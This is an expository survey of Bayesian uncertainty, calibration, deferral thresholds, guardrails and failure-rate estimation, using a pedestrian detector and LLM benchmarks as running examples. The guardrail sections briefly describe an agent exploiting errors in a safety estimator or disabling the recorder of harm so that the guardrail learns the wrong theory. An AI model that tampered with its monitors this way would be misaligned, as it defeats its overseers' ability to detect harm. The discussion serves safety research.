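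Neither repeated sampling nor semantic entropy is Bayesian in the sense of averaging over a posterior. All ten answers come from the same weights and prompt, and differ only through random token choices. The developers could put a uniform prior on the share of "glare" answers and get a Beta(8, 4) posterior, with a 95% credible interval of 39% to 89%. But this interval describes how often the model answers "glare", not how likely glare is to be the cause. A model that has learned something false may give the same false answer all ten times, with a semantic entropy of zero.

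Zhang and colleagues similarly object that all methods that use only the outputs fail to fully capture the uncertainty about the weights after fine-tuning on little data. The criticism is fair, but a developer who cannot see the weights has no alternative. They can still turn the shares or entropies into usable probabilities by fitting a correction to held-out labels.

Stated confidence takes less computation than repeated sampling because it requires only one answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in instruction-tuned models, stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities. Stated confidence is not Bayesian, even if the model's output uses the word "belief", because it is not calculated from a prior and a likelihood. A fitted correction can lower it where it is too high. But if a model outputs 95% for nearly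 every answer, the correction can do little more than replace 95% with the model's overall accuracy. Repeated sampling may then give more information about individual answers.

Developers can apply Bayesian methods to a language model by treating the prompt as the unknown quantity. They write several versions of the question and give each a prior probability. To calculate a version's likelihood, they prompt the model with it on a set of labelled notes and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the correct answers. For a new note, they average the model's answers across the versions, weighting each answer by its version's posterior probability.

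Suppose three versions of a prompt have equal prior probability and total log scores of 8, 9 and 12 on the labelled notes. Their likelihoods are proportional to e⁻⁸, e⁻⁹ and e⁻¹², so their posterior probabilities are 72%, 27% and 1%. If the three versions give a new note a 90%, 60% and 20% chance of describing a missed person, the weighted average is 81%. Prompt ensembling, a simpler method, takes the unweighted average, which is 57%. It does not use Bayes' rule, but it can still show that an answer depends on the wording.

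The Bayesian version includes uncertainty about which prompt is best, but none about the model's weights. With many labelled notes, nearly all the posterior probability will go to one prompt, and the average over prompts will be as overconfident as the model is with that prompt. The Bayesian version also requires a probability for each answer. If the service doesn't provide one, the developers have to use the model's stated confidence or the share of repeated samples that give that answer, and the faults of those numbers carry over into the posterior.

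### Distributions for real-world quantities

Language models can also state whole probability distributions, which an analyst could use as priors. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how good such distributions are on 178 statistics from three public or commercial datasets: 43 about jobs, 61 about company finance and 74 about health. Most of the statistics describe randomly chosen subgroups, for example the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in the blood. The answers can be computed from the data but are unlikely to appear in the models' training text.

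Each model chose a normal, lognormal or Beta distribution for each statistic and gave its parameters. These distributions were compared with estimates based on a nearly flat prior and a few random records, such as five patients. The six models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

Overall, the stated distributions were about as informative as five records. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model and one of the best in the test, the table shows how often its prior mean was closer to the truth than the estimate from the records alone. It also shows how often adding the records to the model's prior gave a better estimate than adding them to the flat prior.

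| Data | Records | Model's prior closer than records | Model's prior plus records better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 37% | 71% |
| Jobs | 30 | 9% | 71% |
| Finance | 5 | 51% | 70% |
| Finance | 30 | 51% | 82% |
| Health | 5 | 74% | 70% |
| Health | 30 | 38% | 50% |

The priors were thus often poor on their own but useful when combined with data. These percentages reflect the number of wins but not their size, so they would not reveal occasional serious harm from a confident but wrong prior.

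Calibration was weaker. The models tended to overestimate, with the true value falling in the lowest quarter of the stated distribution more than 25% of the time. Narrower distributions, which express more confidence, tended to be more accurate for the health statistics, but not consistently for jobs or finance. Changing the instructions, the sampling temperature or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

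An analyst who uses such a distribution as a prior should therefore reduce its weight. Suppose a language model suggests Beta(2, 98) for the pedestrian detector's error rate, the prior that gave a posterior mean of 5% in the first section. If the analyst keeps the mean of 2% but reduces the weight from 100 images to five, the prior becomes Beta(0.1, 4.9) and the posterior mean rises to 7.7%, closer to the 8.8% from a uniform prior. Five is only a rough guide here, because Renda and colleagues did not test models on the failure rates of machines.

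## Deciding when the system should act, defer or stop

Decision theory turns a probability into an action by comparing the *expected loss* of each option, which is the loss in each outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes.

### The braking threshold

Suppose that missing a person costs 1,000 times as much as an unneeded stop, and that right decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that a person is ahead, driving on has an expected loss of 1,000p and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p. Braking is better when

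1,000p > 1 − p, or p > 1/1,001

which is just under 0.1%. In general, the threshold is the cost of an unneeded stop divided by the sum of the two costs. The 2% threshold in earlier examples therefore implied a cost ratio of only 49 to 1. The ratio is a value judgment that no amount of data can supply, and it matters a great deal. A ratio of 100 puts the threshold at about 1%, and a ratio of 10,000 puts it at 0.01%.

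The vehicle can also slow down. If the delay adds a loss of 0.1 and slowing down reduces the loss from a missed person from 1,000 to 50, the expected loss of slowing down is 0.1 + 50p. The best policy is then to drive on when p is below about 0.01%, slow down when it is between 0.01% and 1.8%, and brake when it is higher. Handing control to a human can be added as another action, with its own loss and error rate.

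This rule needs only the posterior predictive probability, which averages predictions over the plausible settings of the weights. Given that average, how much the predictions vary between settings doesn't affect a single choice between driving and braking. This variation is useful if the vehicle can wait for another frame, or if its developers don't fully trust the posterior.

### Calibration near zero

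With a braking threshold of 0.1%, the detector must be well calibrated at very small probabilities. Suppose it outputs 0.05% for a group of images of which 0.2% show a person. The vehicle drives on, although braking would halve the expected loss. In a million such images, it would fail to brake for 2,000 people, compared with the 500 implied by the detector's output. Even if every test image belonged to this group, the error would add only 0.15 percentage points to the expected calibration error (ECE) and about 0.000002 to the Brier score. A good average score is therefore almost no evidence that the vehicle brakes when it should.

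Testing this region takes even more labels than testing near the earlier 2% threshold. If one of 2,000 images with outputs near 0.05% shows a person, the frequency matches the output, but the 95% credible interval under a uniform prior runs from about 0.01% to 0.28%. With ten people in 20,000 images, the interval runs from about 0.03% to 0.09%, so its upper end is just below the threshold. The labels also have to be extremely accurate, because an error rate of one label in 2,000 is as large as the frequency the developers are trying to measure.

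Fitting a single temperature to all the held-out images may not correct the extreme outputs, because the many images with less extreme outputs largely determine its value. The opposite error also causes trouble, because a detector that never outputs less than 0.5% would make the vehicle brake at every frame, and its developers would soon raise the threshold or switch the function off.

### Selective prediction

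In *selective prediction*, the detector answers only if its confidence reaches an *abstention threshold*. Otherwise it leaves the decision to a fallback, such as a second sensor or a human. *Coverage* here means the share of images for which the detector gives an answer (not the interval coverage of earlier sections), and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. A *risk–coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes.

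The table shows invented results for 2,000 held-out images. The last column gives a 95% posterior upper bound on the true error rate, assuming a uniform prior.

| Minimum confidence | Images answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 100% | 160 | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 80% | 64 | 4.0% | 4.9% |
| 90% | 1,200 | 60% | 18 | 1.5% | 2.2% |
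| 95% | 800 | 40% | 6 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 99% | 400 | 20% | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |

For an error rate below 2%, a threshold of 90% looks sufficient from the raw figures, but the posterior shows that the evidence for it is too weak, so the developers should choose 95%. Raising the threshold to 99% would halve the coverage without lowering the upper limit on the error rate, because only 400 images would be left to support the estimate. Picking the best of several thresholds also favours one that did well by chance, so the developers should confirm their choice on new images.

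The curve depends only on how confidence ranks the images, so temperature scaling cannot improve it for a two-class detector. The braking rule also requires the probabilities themselves to be accurate.

Deferring helps only if the fallback makes fewer errors than the detector on the deferred images. Suppose a remote operator is wrong on 15% of them, regardless of difficulty. The detector made 96 errors (24%) on the 400 images below 80% confidence, so handing these over would prevent about 36 errors. It made 46 errors (11.5%) on the 400 images between 80% and 90%, so handing those over would add about 14. In the table, a false alarm and a missed person also count equally. A better curve for the vehicle would show the share of missed people among the images where it keeps driving.

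### Unfamiliar inputs

A vehicle's neural network can give a high-confidence answer for an image unlike anything in its training data, so a confidence threshold may not catch the image. Developers can add a second threshold on epistemic uncertainty, measured for example by the mutual information between the network's answer and its weights. They set this threshold at the 99th percentile of the values for familiar held-out images, and the vehicle slows down whenever the value for a new image is higher.

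This sets the false-alarm rate on familiar images at about 1%, but no similar procedure can set the detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar images. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the alarm catches 60% of those. In 100,000 images, it will catch 60 unfamiliar ones, miss 40 and raise 999 false alarms. About 94% of the alarms are then false, which is tolerable if the response is to slow down slightly, but probably not if it is to wake a human.

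The method cannot catch a confident error. For example, a person might cross the road behind a large sheet of plywood. If no training image showed anything like this, every plausible setting of the weights may give a 0.01% chance that a person is there. Because the settings agree, the mutual information is close to zero, and the average probability is far below the braking threshold. The networks trained on digits in an earlier section had a similar fault, since they were usually less uncertain about clothing than about digits.

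Xu and colleagues point out that a Bayesian network is not guaranteed to assign high uncertainty to wrong predictions unless its training enforces this. They also describe a measure from earlier work, the share of predictions that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. A detector tested on 1,000 images would score 95% if 900 predictions were accurate and certain and 50 were inaccurate and uncertain. If 20 of the other 50 were confident errors, the score would not reveal them, although they are the only errors for which the vehicle gets no warning.

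A sensor that fails in different circumstances from a camera, such as radar, offers better protection than a more elaborate posterior over the same camera images. Developers also have to estimate the failure rate of any such monitor.

### Uncertainty in brain-tumour scans

Medicine provides some of the most detailed evidence on deferral, because a doctor is usually available to take over. In *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues (2026) trained networks to outline meningiomas, the most common tumours that start in the brain or its lining. They used 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients and aimed to give a 95% interval for each tumour's volume, so that a doctor comparing two scans could tell real growth from measurement error.

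Their method uses an ensemble of *evidential* networks instead of a posterior over weights. For each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), a network outputs two non-negative numbers called evidence, one for tumour and one against. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Beta distribution for the probability of tumour. Evidence of 8 for and 0 against gives Beta(9, 1), with a mean of 90%, and no evidence either way gives a uniform distribution. The calculation resembles the Beta update for an error rate, but the distribution is not derived from a prior and likelihood, because the evidence is not a count of observations. The network learns to output it by training on a loss function that rewards certainty where the outline is right and penalizes it where the outline is wrong.

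An earlier version of the paper, *Segmenting with Confidence*, explains that a single evidential network doesn't account for uncertainty about its own weights. The method therefore trains five networks and combines their Beta distributions. Disagreement among the five represents uncertainty about the weights, as in any deep ensemble, and the same doubts apply about how Bayesian this approach is.

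The method estimates a range for the volume by drawing 1,000 probabilities for each voxel. The lower limit is the total volume of the voxels whose 2.5th percentile is above 50%, and the upper limit is the total volume of those whose 97.5th percentile is at least 50%. This would be a true 95% interval only if the probabilities of all voxels rose and fell together, so its coverage has to be checked against measured volumes.

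The researchers did this on 68 scans from 43 other patients at their own hospital, and on 353 patients from another hospital.

| Method | Coverage at own hospital | Coverage at other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Five evidential networks, mixed designs | 93% | 72.8% |
| Five evidential networks, one design | 87% | 60.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 66–72% | 17.6–20.7% |

The 93% coverage is consistent with the 95% target, but 68 scans are too few to show that the target was met. Under a uniform prior, the credible interval for the true coverage is about 84% to 97%, and it should be even wider because some patients contributed several scans. The mixed ensemble achieved its coverage partly because its ranges were wider than dropout's.

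At the other hospital, the outlines were as good as before. The mixed ensemble's median overlap with the human outlines was 0.93 in both places (1 is a perfect match). Yet more than a quarter of the true volumes fell outside their 95% ranges, perhaps partly because the skull had been removed from the second set of images but not the first. A hospital that checked only accuracy before adopting the system would have missed the problem, and its doctors could have mistaken measurement error for growth. Guennoun and colleagues did not measure the effect on doctors' decisions. Their university has applied for a patent on the method, according to UCSF's *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*.

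### What clinicians do with the uncertainty

Studies that observed clinicians give mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found only two studies that tested the effect of showing clinicians the AI's certainty. In one, clinicians diagnosed more accurately overall when they saw it, but did worse when the certainty shown was very high. The review suggests one explanation is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. If so, a confident error can also mislead the clinician who is meant to catch it.

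*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who had ordinary AI advice with clinicians who had selective prediction, which withholds doubtful predictions. Selective prediction reduced the overall harm from automation bias but increased false negatives. For a disease that is dangerous to miss, the ordinary system could therefore have a lower expected loss even if selective prediction leads to fewer errors in total.

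Other experiments suggest that a displayed uncertainty score may have little influence. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified blood cells using a model's predictions and uncertainty scores. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The sample is tiny, and some agreement was to be expected because the test deliberately included wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

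*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* measured clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses. With the AI's certainty shown, their mean confidence was 7.82 when the AI was confident and 7.69 when it was not. Without it, the means were 7.54 and 7.47, so showing the certainty widened the gap by only about 0.06 points.

Measuring users' trust in a system is a poor substitute for measuring their decisions. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 assessments of AI outlines, with and without uncertainty information. When they had this information, their trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. These changes are an improvement only if the physicians still caught the bad outlines, which neither figure measures. *Artificial Intelligence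 in Gastroenterology*, a review, argues that the goal should be for clinicians to rely on the system when it is likely to be right. It describes a randomized study of a disease of the oesophagus in which clinicians disregarded correct AI advice in 16% of cases and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to wrong ones after seeing the AI's assessment.

Combining human and machine opinions on every case may also be more effective than dividing the cases between them. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* reports the AUC, the percentage chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 83.0 for radiologists alone, 84.3 when the AI's opinion replaced theirs in uncertain cases, 85.9 for the AI alone, and 88.4 for a model that combined both opinions.

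### A cautious bound on harm

The braking rule averages over everything the developers consider possible, so a serious danger with a low posterior probability may hardly affect the result. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more cautious rule for AI systems that act in the world. A *guardrail*, a separate program that can veto actions, calculates the probability that an action will cause harm under several theories of how the world works. It rejects the action if that probability is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory.

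Suppose three theories about the pedestrian detector remain possible on a dark road.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm from driving on |
|---|---|---|
| The camera works normally | 90% | 0.01% |
| The lens is slightly dirty | 9% | 0.02% |
| The detector misses dark clothing | 1% | 5% |

The average chance of harm is 0.06%, which is below the 0.1% threshold, so the vehicle would drive on. A guardrail that used the third theory's estimate of 5% would stop it.

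A number α between 0 and 1 sets how plausible a theory has to be for the guardrail to keep it. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. Here, with α = 0.05, it keeps the first two theories and allows the vehicle to drive. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three and stops the vehicle.

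The main theorem tells the developers how small α must be. Let π be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ × π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every moment and for every action:

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm among the theories kept

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior probability. Let w be that posterior probability now, and w_j the probability of each theory j. After an observation z, Bayes' rule changes the reciprocal from 1/w to

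Σ_j w_j P_j(z) / (w × P_true(z))

Averaging the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior over observations that the theory generates cancels P_true(z) and leaves at most (1/w) × Σ_j w_j, which is 1/w. The reciprocal therefore never grows on average, and a non-negative quantity with this property has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ × π. Since α is smaller than δ × π, the guardrail then always keeps the true theory, and the highest harm estimate among the theories it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's.

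The theorem holds even when observations depend on one another and on the system's own actions. It assumes that the theories form a finite or infinite list, that the true theory is on the list and has a prior probability above zero, and that the guardrail computes the posterior exactly. Each theory must also assign a probability to harm, defined as an event that either happens or doesn't.

A second theorem covers independent observations from a fixed distribution. It uses the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and chance of harm, the third in the table. With enough data, that theory's estimate is at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is needed.

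The assumption that the true theory is on the list is the hardest to defend. If the true theory is missing, the model is misspecified, and the theories that end up with the highest posterior probability may fit the observations well but still underestimate a rare harm.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions. Each action has ten features that are on or off, and its average reward depends on a hidden pattern of ten more on-off values. This gives 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. The agent learns from its rewards and prefers actions with high expected reward, but any reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game, so seeking reward conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games with each guardrail, each lasting at most 25 steps.

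With a small α, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected little, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than a simpler guardrail that used the average chance of harm. The cautious rule therefore had no clear practical advantage in this experiment, even though the game met all the theorem's assumptions.

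Each theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so the theorem's 95% guarantee requires an extremely cautious α, below 0.00005. Larger values overestimated harm more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for fairly safe actions. When an action had a true 50% chance of harm, a large α usually underestimated that chance.

Even a guardrail that calculated risk from the true theory allowed many explosions when it accepted any action with up to a 10% chance of harm. Twenty-five independent actions at 10% each have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. The vehicle has the same problem, since 1,000 independent decisions that each carry a 0.1% risk give a 63% chance of at least one accident. The limit for each action therefore has to come from the acceptable risk for the whole journey.

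### Computing the bound and defining harm

Bengio and colleagues list computation among their open problems. A theory of the real world is far larger than a pattern of ten values, and finding the set of plausible theories is harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest training neural networks to estimate the necessary probabilities quickly. The guarantee would then depend on how well those networks are calibrated, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the networks' errors. They also list overcaution, because some theories that wrongly predict harm may remain consistent with any amount of data.

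Defining harm may be harder still. Developers don't have to write a formal rule, but the system needs data about which outcomes are harmful. One theory might define harm as someone being hurt, and another as the system recording an injury. While the recording works, both theories make the same predictions, so no data can separate them. If an agent disables the recorder, the data will start to favour the wrong theory. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories until the first failure. It could then block the first attempt at tampering, but only if tampering itself counts as harm under the correct theory.

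*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves a more general limit for language models that can produce any finite text. A program can block every forbidden output and allow every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, even a precise definition of harm would not make a perfect guardrail possible. The theorem on cautious bounds is consistent with this result because it permits unnecessary rejections. Those rejections have drawbacks too, and some are unsafe, as when a vehicle stops on a motorway.

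### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses this last point and the trustworthiness of the predictor. It describes a system that would estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the system learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers.

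One guardrail compares the predicted probability of harm if the system gives an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. It converts each probability p to log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if the first value exceeds the second by more than a set limit. For example, if the chance of harm is 0.3% with the answer and 0.1% without it, the difference in log-odds is 1.1.

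The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would cause more than a set level of harm even behind its guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates, and that C is small because training never rewards such coordination. These are plausibility arguments, and Bengio and colleagues specify the design's data-processing stage only as a list of requirements, so nobody can yet measure R or C.

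They answer the problem of computation by arguing that approximation errors call for safety margins, and for abstaining when uncertainty is large, but give the predictor no motive to deceive. This is reasonable as far as deception goes, but it does not make the estimates accurate. The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, which can be wrong if the data contain too little about a hazard. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from the nonprofit behind the work, says that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, larger systems built on the predictor, or one-off honest mistakes. A pedestrian detector is most likely to miss someone through an honest mistake.

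## Estimating failure rates from tests and field data

A vehicle that follows the rules in the previous section can still fail too often to drive on public roads. To find out whether it does, its developers have to estimate the failure rate of the whole detector, which they can't get from a confidence value for a single image.

Suppose that in 10,000 recorded approaches to a crossing with a person on it, a pedestrian detector misses the person ten times. With a uniform prior, the posterior for the failure rate is Beta(11, 9,991). Its mean is 0.11%, and its 95% credible interval runs from 0.06% to 0.18%.

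Users usually care about a longer run of cases. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, criticize evaluations that stop at the failure rate, because standards define software reliability as the probability of operating without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. For a Beta(a, b) posterior over the failure rate, the probability of no failure in the next n cases is

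B(a, b + n) / B(a, b)

where B is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density add up to one. For the detector this gives about 90% for the next 100 cases and 35% for the next 1,000.

These figures depend on three assumptions: the cases are independent, the failure rate is constant, and the test cases come from the *operational profile*, the distribution of situations the system meets in real use. Real tests often break all three. Successive video frames of one scene are not independent, a software update can change the failure rate, and test drives may take place mostly in good weather. The choice of prior also matters much more if a test shows no failures (see the next section).

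### Why one pooled rate misleads

Suppose the developers split the 10,000 cases by weather.

| Weather | Cases | Failures | Raw rate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 9,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.01–0.08% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 8 | 0.80% | 0.4–1.6% |
| All | 10,000 | 10 | 0.10% | 0.06–0.18% |

The pooled failure rate of 0.10% applies when 10% of cases are rainy. If rain makes up 30% of real use, the expected rate is 0.7 × 0.022% + 0.3 × 0.80%, or about 0.26%. That is outside the pooled interval, and more tests with the same mix of weather would not correct the estimate.

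To get a posterior for the failure rate in real use, the developers can draw one rate from each weather's posterior, average the two with weights of 70% and 30%, and repeat. The resulting posterior has a mean of 0.29% and a 95% interval of about 0.14% to 0.50%. Rain contributes about 98% of its variance, so the next tests should be in the rain. The 30% share for rain is also an estimate. With the raw rates, the overall failure rate would be 0.18% if rain's share were 20%, and 0.33% if it were 40%.

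The order of the cases matters too. If the weather varies independently from case to case, the chance of no failure in the next 1,000 cases is about 8%, rather than the 35% given by the pooled posterior. But rain comes in spells. If each block of 1,000 cases is either all clear or all rainy, the chance rises to 51%, because most blocks are clear and the failures are concentrated in the rainy ones. The average failure rate is the same in both calculations, so it doesn't determine reliability by itself.

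### CUBICS and failure rates by situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, turn this approach into a method for learning from field data. The developers run the detector in *shadow mode*, in which it processes real images but can't affect the vehicle. They define situations as combinations of conditions, such as rain at night, and keep a separate estimate for each situation.

CUBICS expresses each estimate in *subjective logic*, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. After r successes and s failures, these are

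belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

where W is the weight of the prior, usually 2. The estimated chance of success is the belief plus a × the uncertainty, where a is the chance assumed before any data. For the detector in the rain, belief is 0.990, disbelief 0.008 and uncertainty 0.002. With a = 0.5, the estimate is 99.1%, exactly the posterior mean from a uniform prior. Subjective logic is therefore the Beta update in another notation, with the advantage that a reader can see at once how thin the evidence is.

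The vehicle may be unsure which situation it is in. If it assigns 80% to clear weather and 20% to rain, and the detector fails, CUBICS adds 0.8 of a failure to the clear-weather count and 0.2 to the rain count. This is simple but not quite Bayesian, because the failure is evidence of rain. With the raw failure rates in the table, Bayes' rule would lower the probability of clear weather after a failure from 80% to 10%. The simpler update therefore makes the failure rates in the two situations look more alike than they are.

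Herd and colleagues tested CUBICS on YOLOv12, an object detector they trained on BDD100K, a set of 100,000 annotated driving images. They counted each labelled person in the validation images as a trial and each missed person as a failure. The table shows some of the results, with credible intervals calculated from their counts.

| Situation | People | Detected | Estimated detection rate | 95% credible interval |
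|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65.3% | 65–66% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65.0% | 64–66% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58.1% | 53–63% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25.0% | 10–44% |

The rate in fog is much lower than the pooled rate. Herd and colleagues treat fog at dawn or dusk as a situation that needs more testing, but even the top of its interval is far below the 65% estimated for clear daytime. Unless the 22 people come from just a few images, the data already show a weakness. Changing the prior's assumed chance of success from 0.1 to 0.9 moved the fog estimate from 21.7% to 28.3%, while the clear-daytime estimate stayed at 65.0%.

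The experiment did not test a change in the mix of situations, because Herd and colleagues took the frequency of each situation from the same images. The weighted average therefore equals the pooled rate, but its uncertainty was 21 times larger, which they regard as more honest. If the images were a random sample of real use, however, the ordinary pooled posterior would already be right for the overall rate. Much of the extra uncertainty therefore seems to come from subjective logic's rules for combining opinions.

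Dividing the data by ten yes-or-no conditions creates 1,024 situations, most of them with little or no data. In the test set, only one truck appeared on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. CUBICS never discounts old results, so its estimates can be slow to reflect a change in the failure rate, and it provides no information about situations that nobody defined. It counts a missed pedestrian far away the same as one directly ahead, so these detection rates are not rates of dangerous failures. Herd and colleagues suggest hierarchical models for situations with little data. Other methods, described in a later section, combine the operational profile with evidence about robustness to small changes in the input.

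### Hierarchical models for language-model tests

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so evaluators often ask each question more than once. They must then decide whether to estimate the failure rate on these particular questions or on all questions of the same kind.

Suppose a model answers 20 questions 50 times each, always getting 16 of them right and the other four wrong. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent gives a 95% credible interval of about 77% to 82% for its success rate. That interval is far too narrow for new questions of the same kind, because the evaluators have seen only 20 independent questions, which give an interval of 58% to 92%. It is too wide for the original 20 questions, where the success rate is almost certainly very close to 80%.

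Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, developed a framework at the UK AI Security Institute for data with this nested structure. It uses hierarchical Bayesian regression models. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer are

overall level + domain effect + question effect

Each kind of effect has a normal distribution whose width the model estimates from the data. If questions differ greatly, 50 runs of one question have little effect on the model's estimate for another. The model also pulls the estimates for domains with few questions towards the overall level, as the hierarchical correction in an earlier section did for snow.

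*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with alternatives. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure gave biased estimates, which could lead evaluators to see differences between AI models that don't exist. Resampling whole groups of results accounted for the structure, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. The hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

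### Scores with several categories

Some tests award partial credit or record refusals separately. For these tests, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) use the Dirichlet distribution in *Don't Pass@k*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. With a uniform prior, the evaluator adds one to the count for each outcome. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a partly right answer 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, and a model that answers a question ten times gets six answers right, three partly right and one wrong. The posterior mean score is (7 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 13, or 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The score for a whole test is the average over its questions.

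Hariri and colleagues propose their Bayesian method as a replacement for *Pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They ranked 11 models on competition mathematics and checked how many runs per question each method needed before its ranking settled on the one based on all 80 runs. On two of the four tests, their method needed about 44 and 27 runs on average, compared with 70 and 49 for Pass@k. However, they prove that with a uniform prior, their method ranks models in the same order as average score does. The faster convergence therefore comes from dropping Pass@k, and the Bayesian part adds the uncertainty estimate.

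Some researchers advise against declaring a winner when two models' credible intervals overlap. This is stricter than it sounds, because two equally wide 95% intervals separate only when the posterior probability that the ranking is right reaches about 99.7%.

The method is less suitable for estimating a failure rate, because each question has its own uniform prior and the effects of these priors add up. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and never fails. The estimated failure rate for every question is 1/12, so the average is 8.3%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points. An average of 8.3% is far too high after 1,000 answers without a failure. A single uniform prior on the overall rate would give 0.1%. Adding the same amount to every question can badly distort an absolute estimate, even though it can't change a ranking. A hierarchical model avoids this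 because it uses all the questions together to estimate how common failures are.

### Choosing the next prompt

Some summaries of a test may be more useful than the average. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* also estimates how many prompts a model passes with high probability, and how often it passes the prompt it fails most. On 27 web-search questions from the GAIA benchmark, a single run suggested that an AI agent could answer 17. After repeated runs, the most probable number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was six. On a set of harmful requests that the model should refuse, there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time, so an attacker who repeated that request would almost always succeed quickly.

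As in the active assessment described earlier, the evaluator uses Beta posteriors to choose the next test, running the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty about how many prompts have pass rates above a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 90% and the prior is uniform. If the model has passed a prompt ten times out of ten, there is a 69% probability that the prompt's pass rate is above the threshold, so another run is useful. If the model has passed it only twice out of ten, the pass rate is almost certainly below the threshold, and another run would reduce the uncertainty very little. A Bayesian posterior stays valid when earlier results determine the next prompt, whereas many standard confidence intervals assume a sample size fixed in advance.

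On two benchmarks for AI agents, this saved 43–44% of the runs on average. On the harmful requests, it saved almost nothing with a threshold of 95%, because the model's refusal rate for nearly every request was near or above the threshold. With thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54–84%. When there are few runs, the result still depends on the prior. A uniform prior gives each prompt only a 10% chance of a pass rate above 90%, so the estimated number of reliable prompts tends to start too low.

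### Usage weights and sets of priors

The language-model methods above leave out the operational profile or assume that the benchmark represents it. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues include it explicitly in HIP-LLM, which divides a model's use into domains such as coding, and these into subdomains such as Python. The overall success rate is

Σ W_i Σ Ω_ij θ_ij

where θ_ij is the success rate in subdomain j of domain i, Ω_ij is that subdomain's share of the domain's use, and W_i is the domain's share of all use.

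An estimate of the overall success rate can depend as much on how the datasets are weighted as on which model is tested. In the researchers' tests, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had an average success rate of about 45% on two coding datasets and 73% on two reading datasets. These figures imply an overall success rate of about 50% for someone who uses it for coding 80% of the time and reading the rest, and about 67% for someone with the opposite mix. For their main experiments, the researchers weighted each dataset by its size, which is convenient but does not match any real user's mix of tasks.

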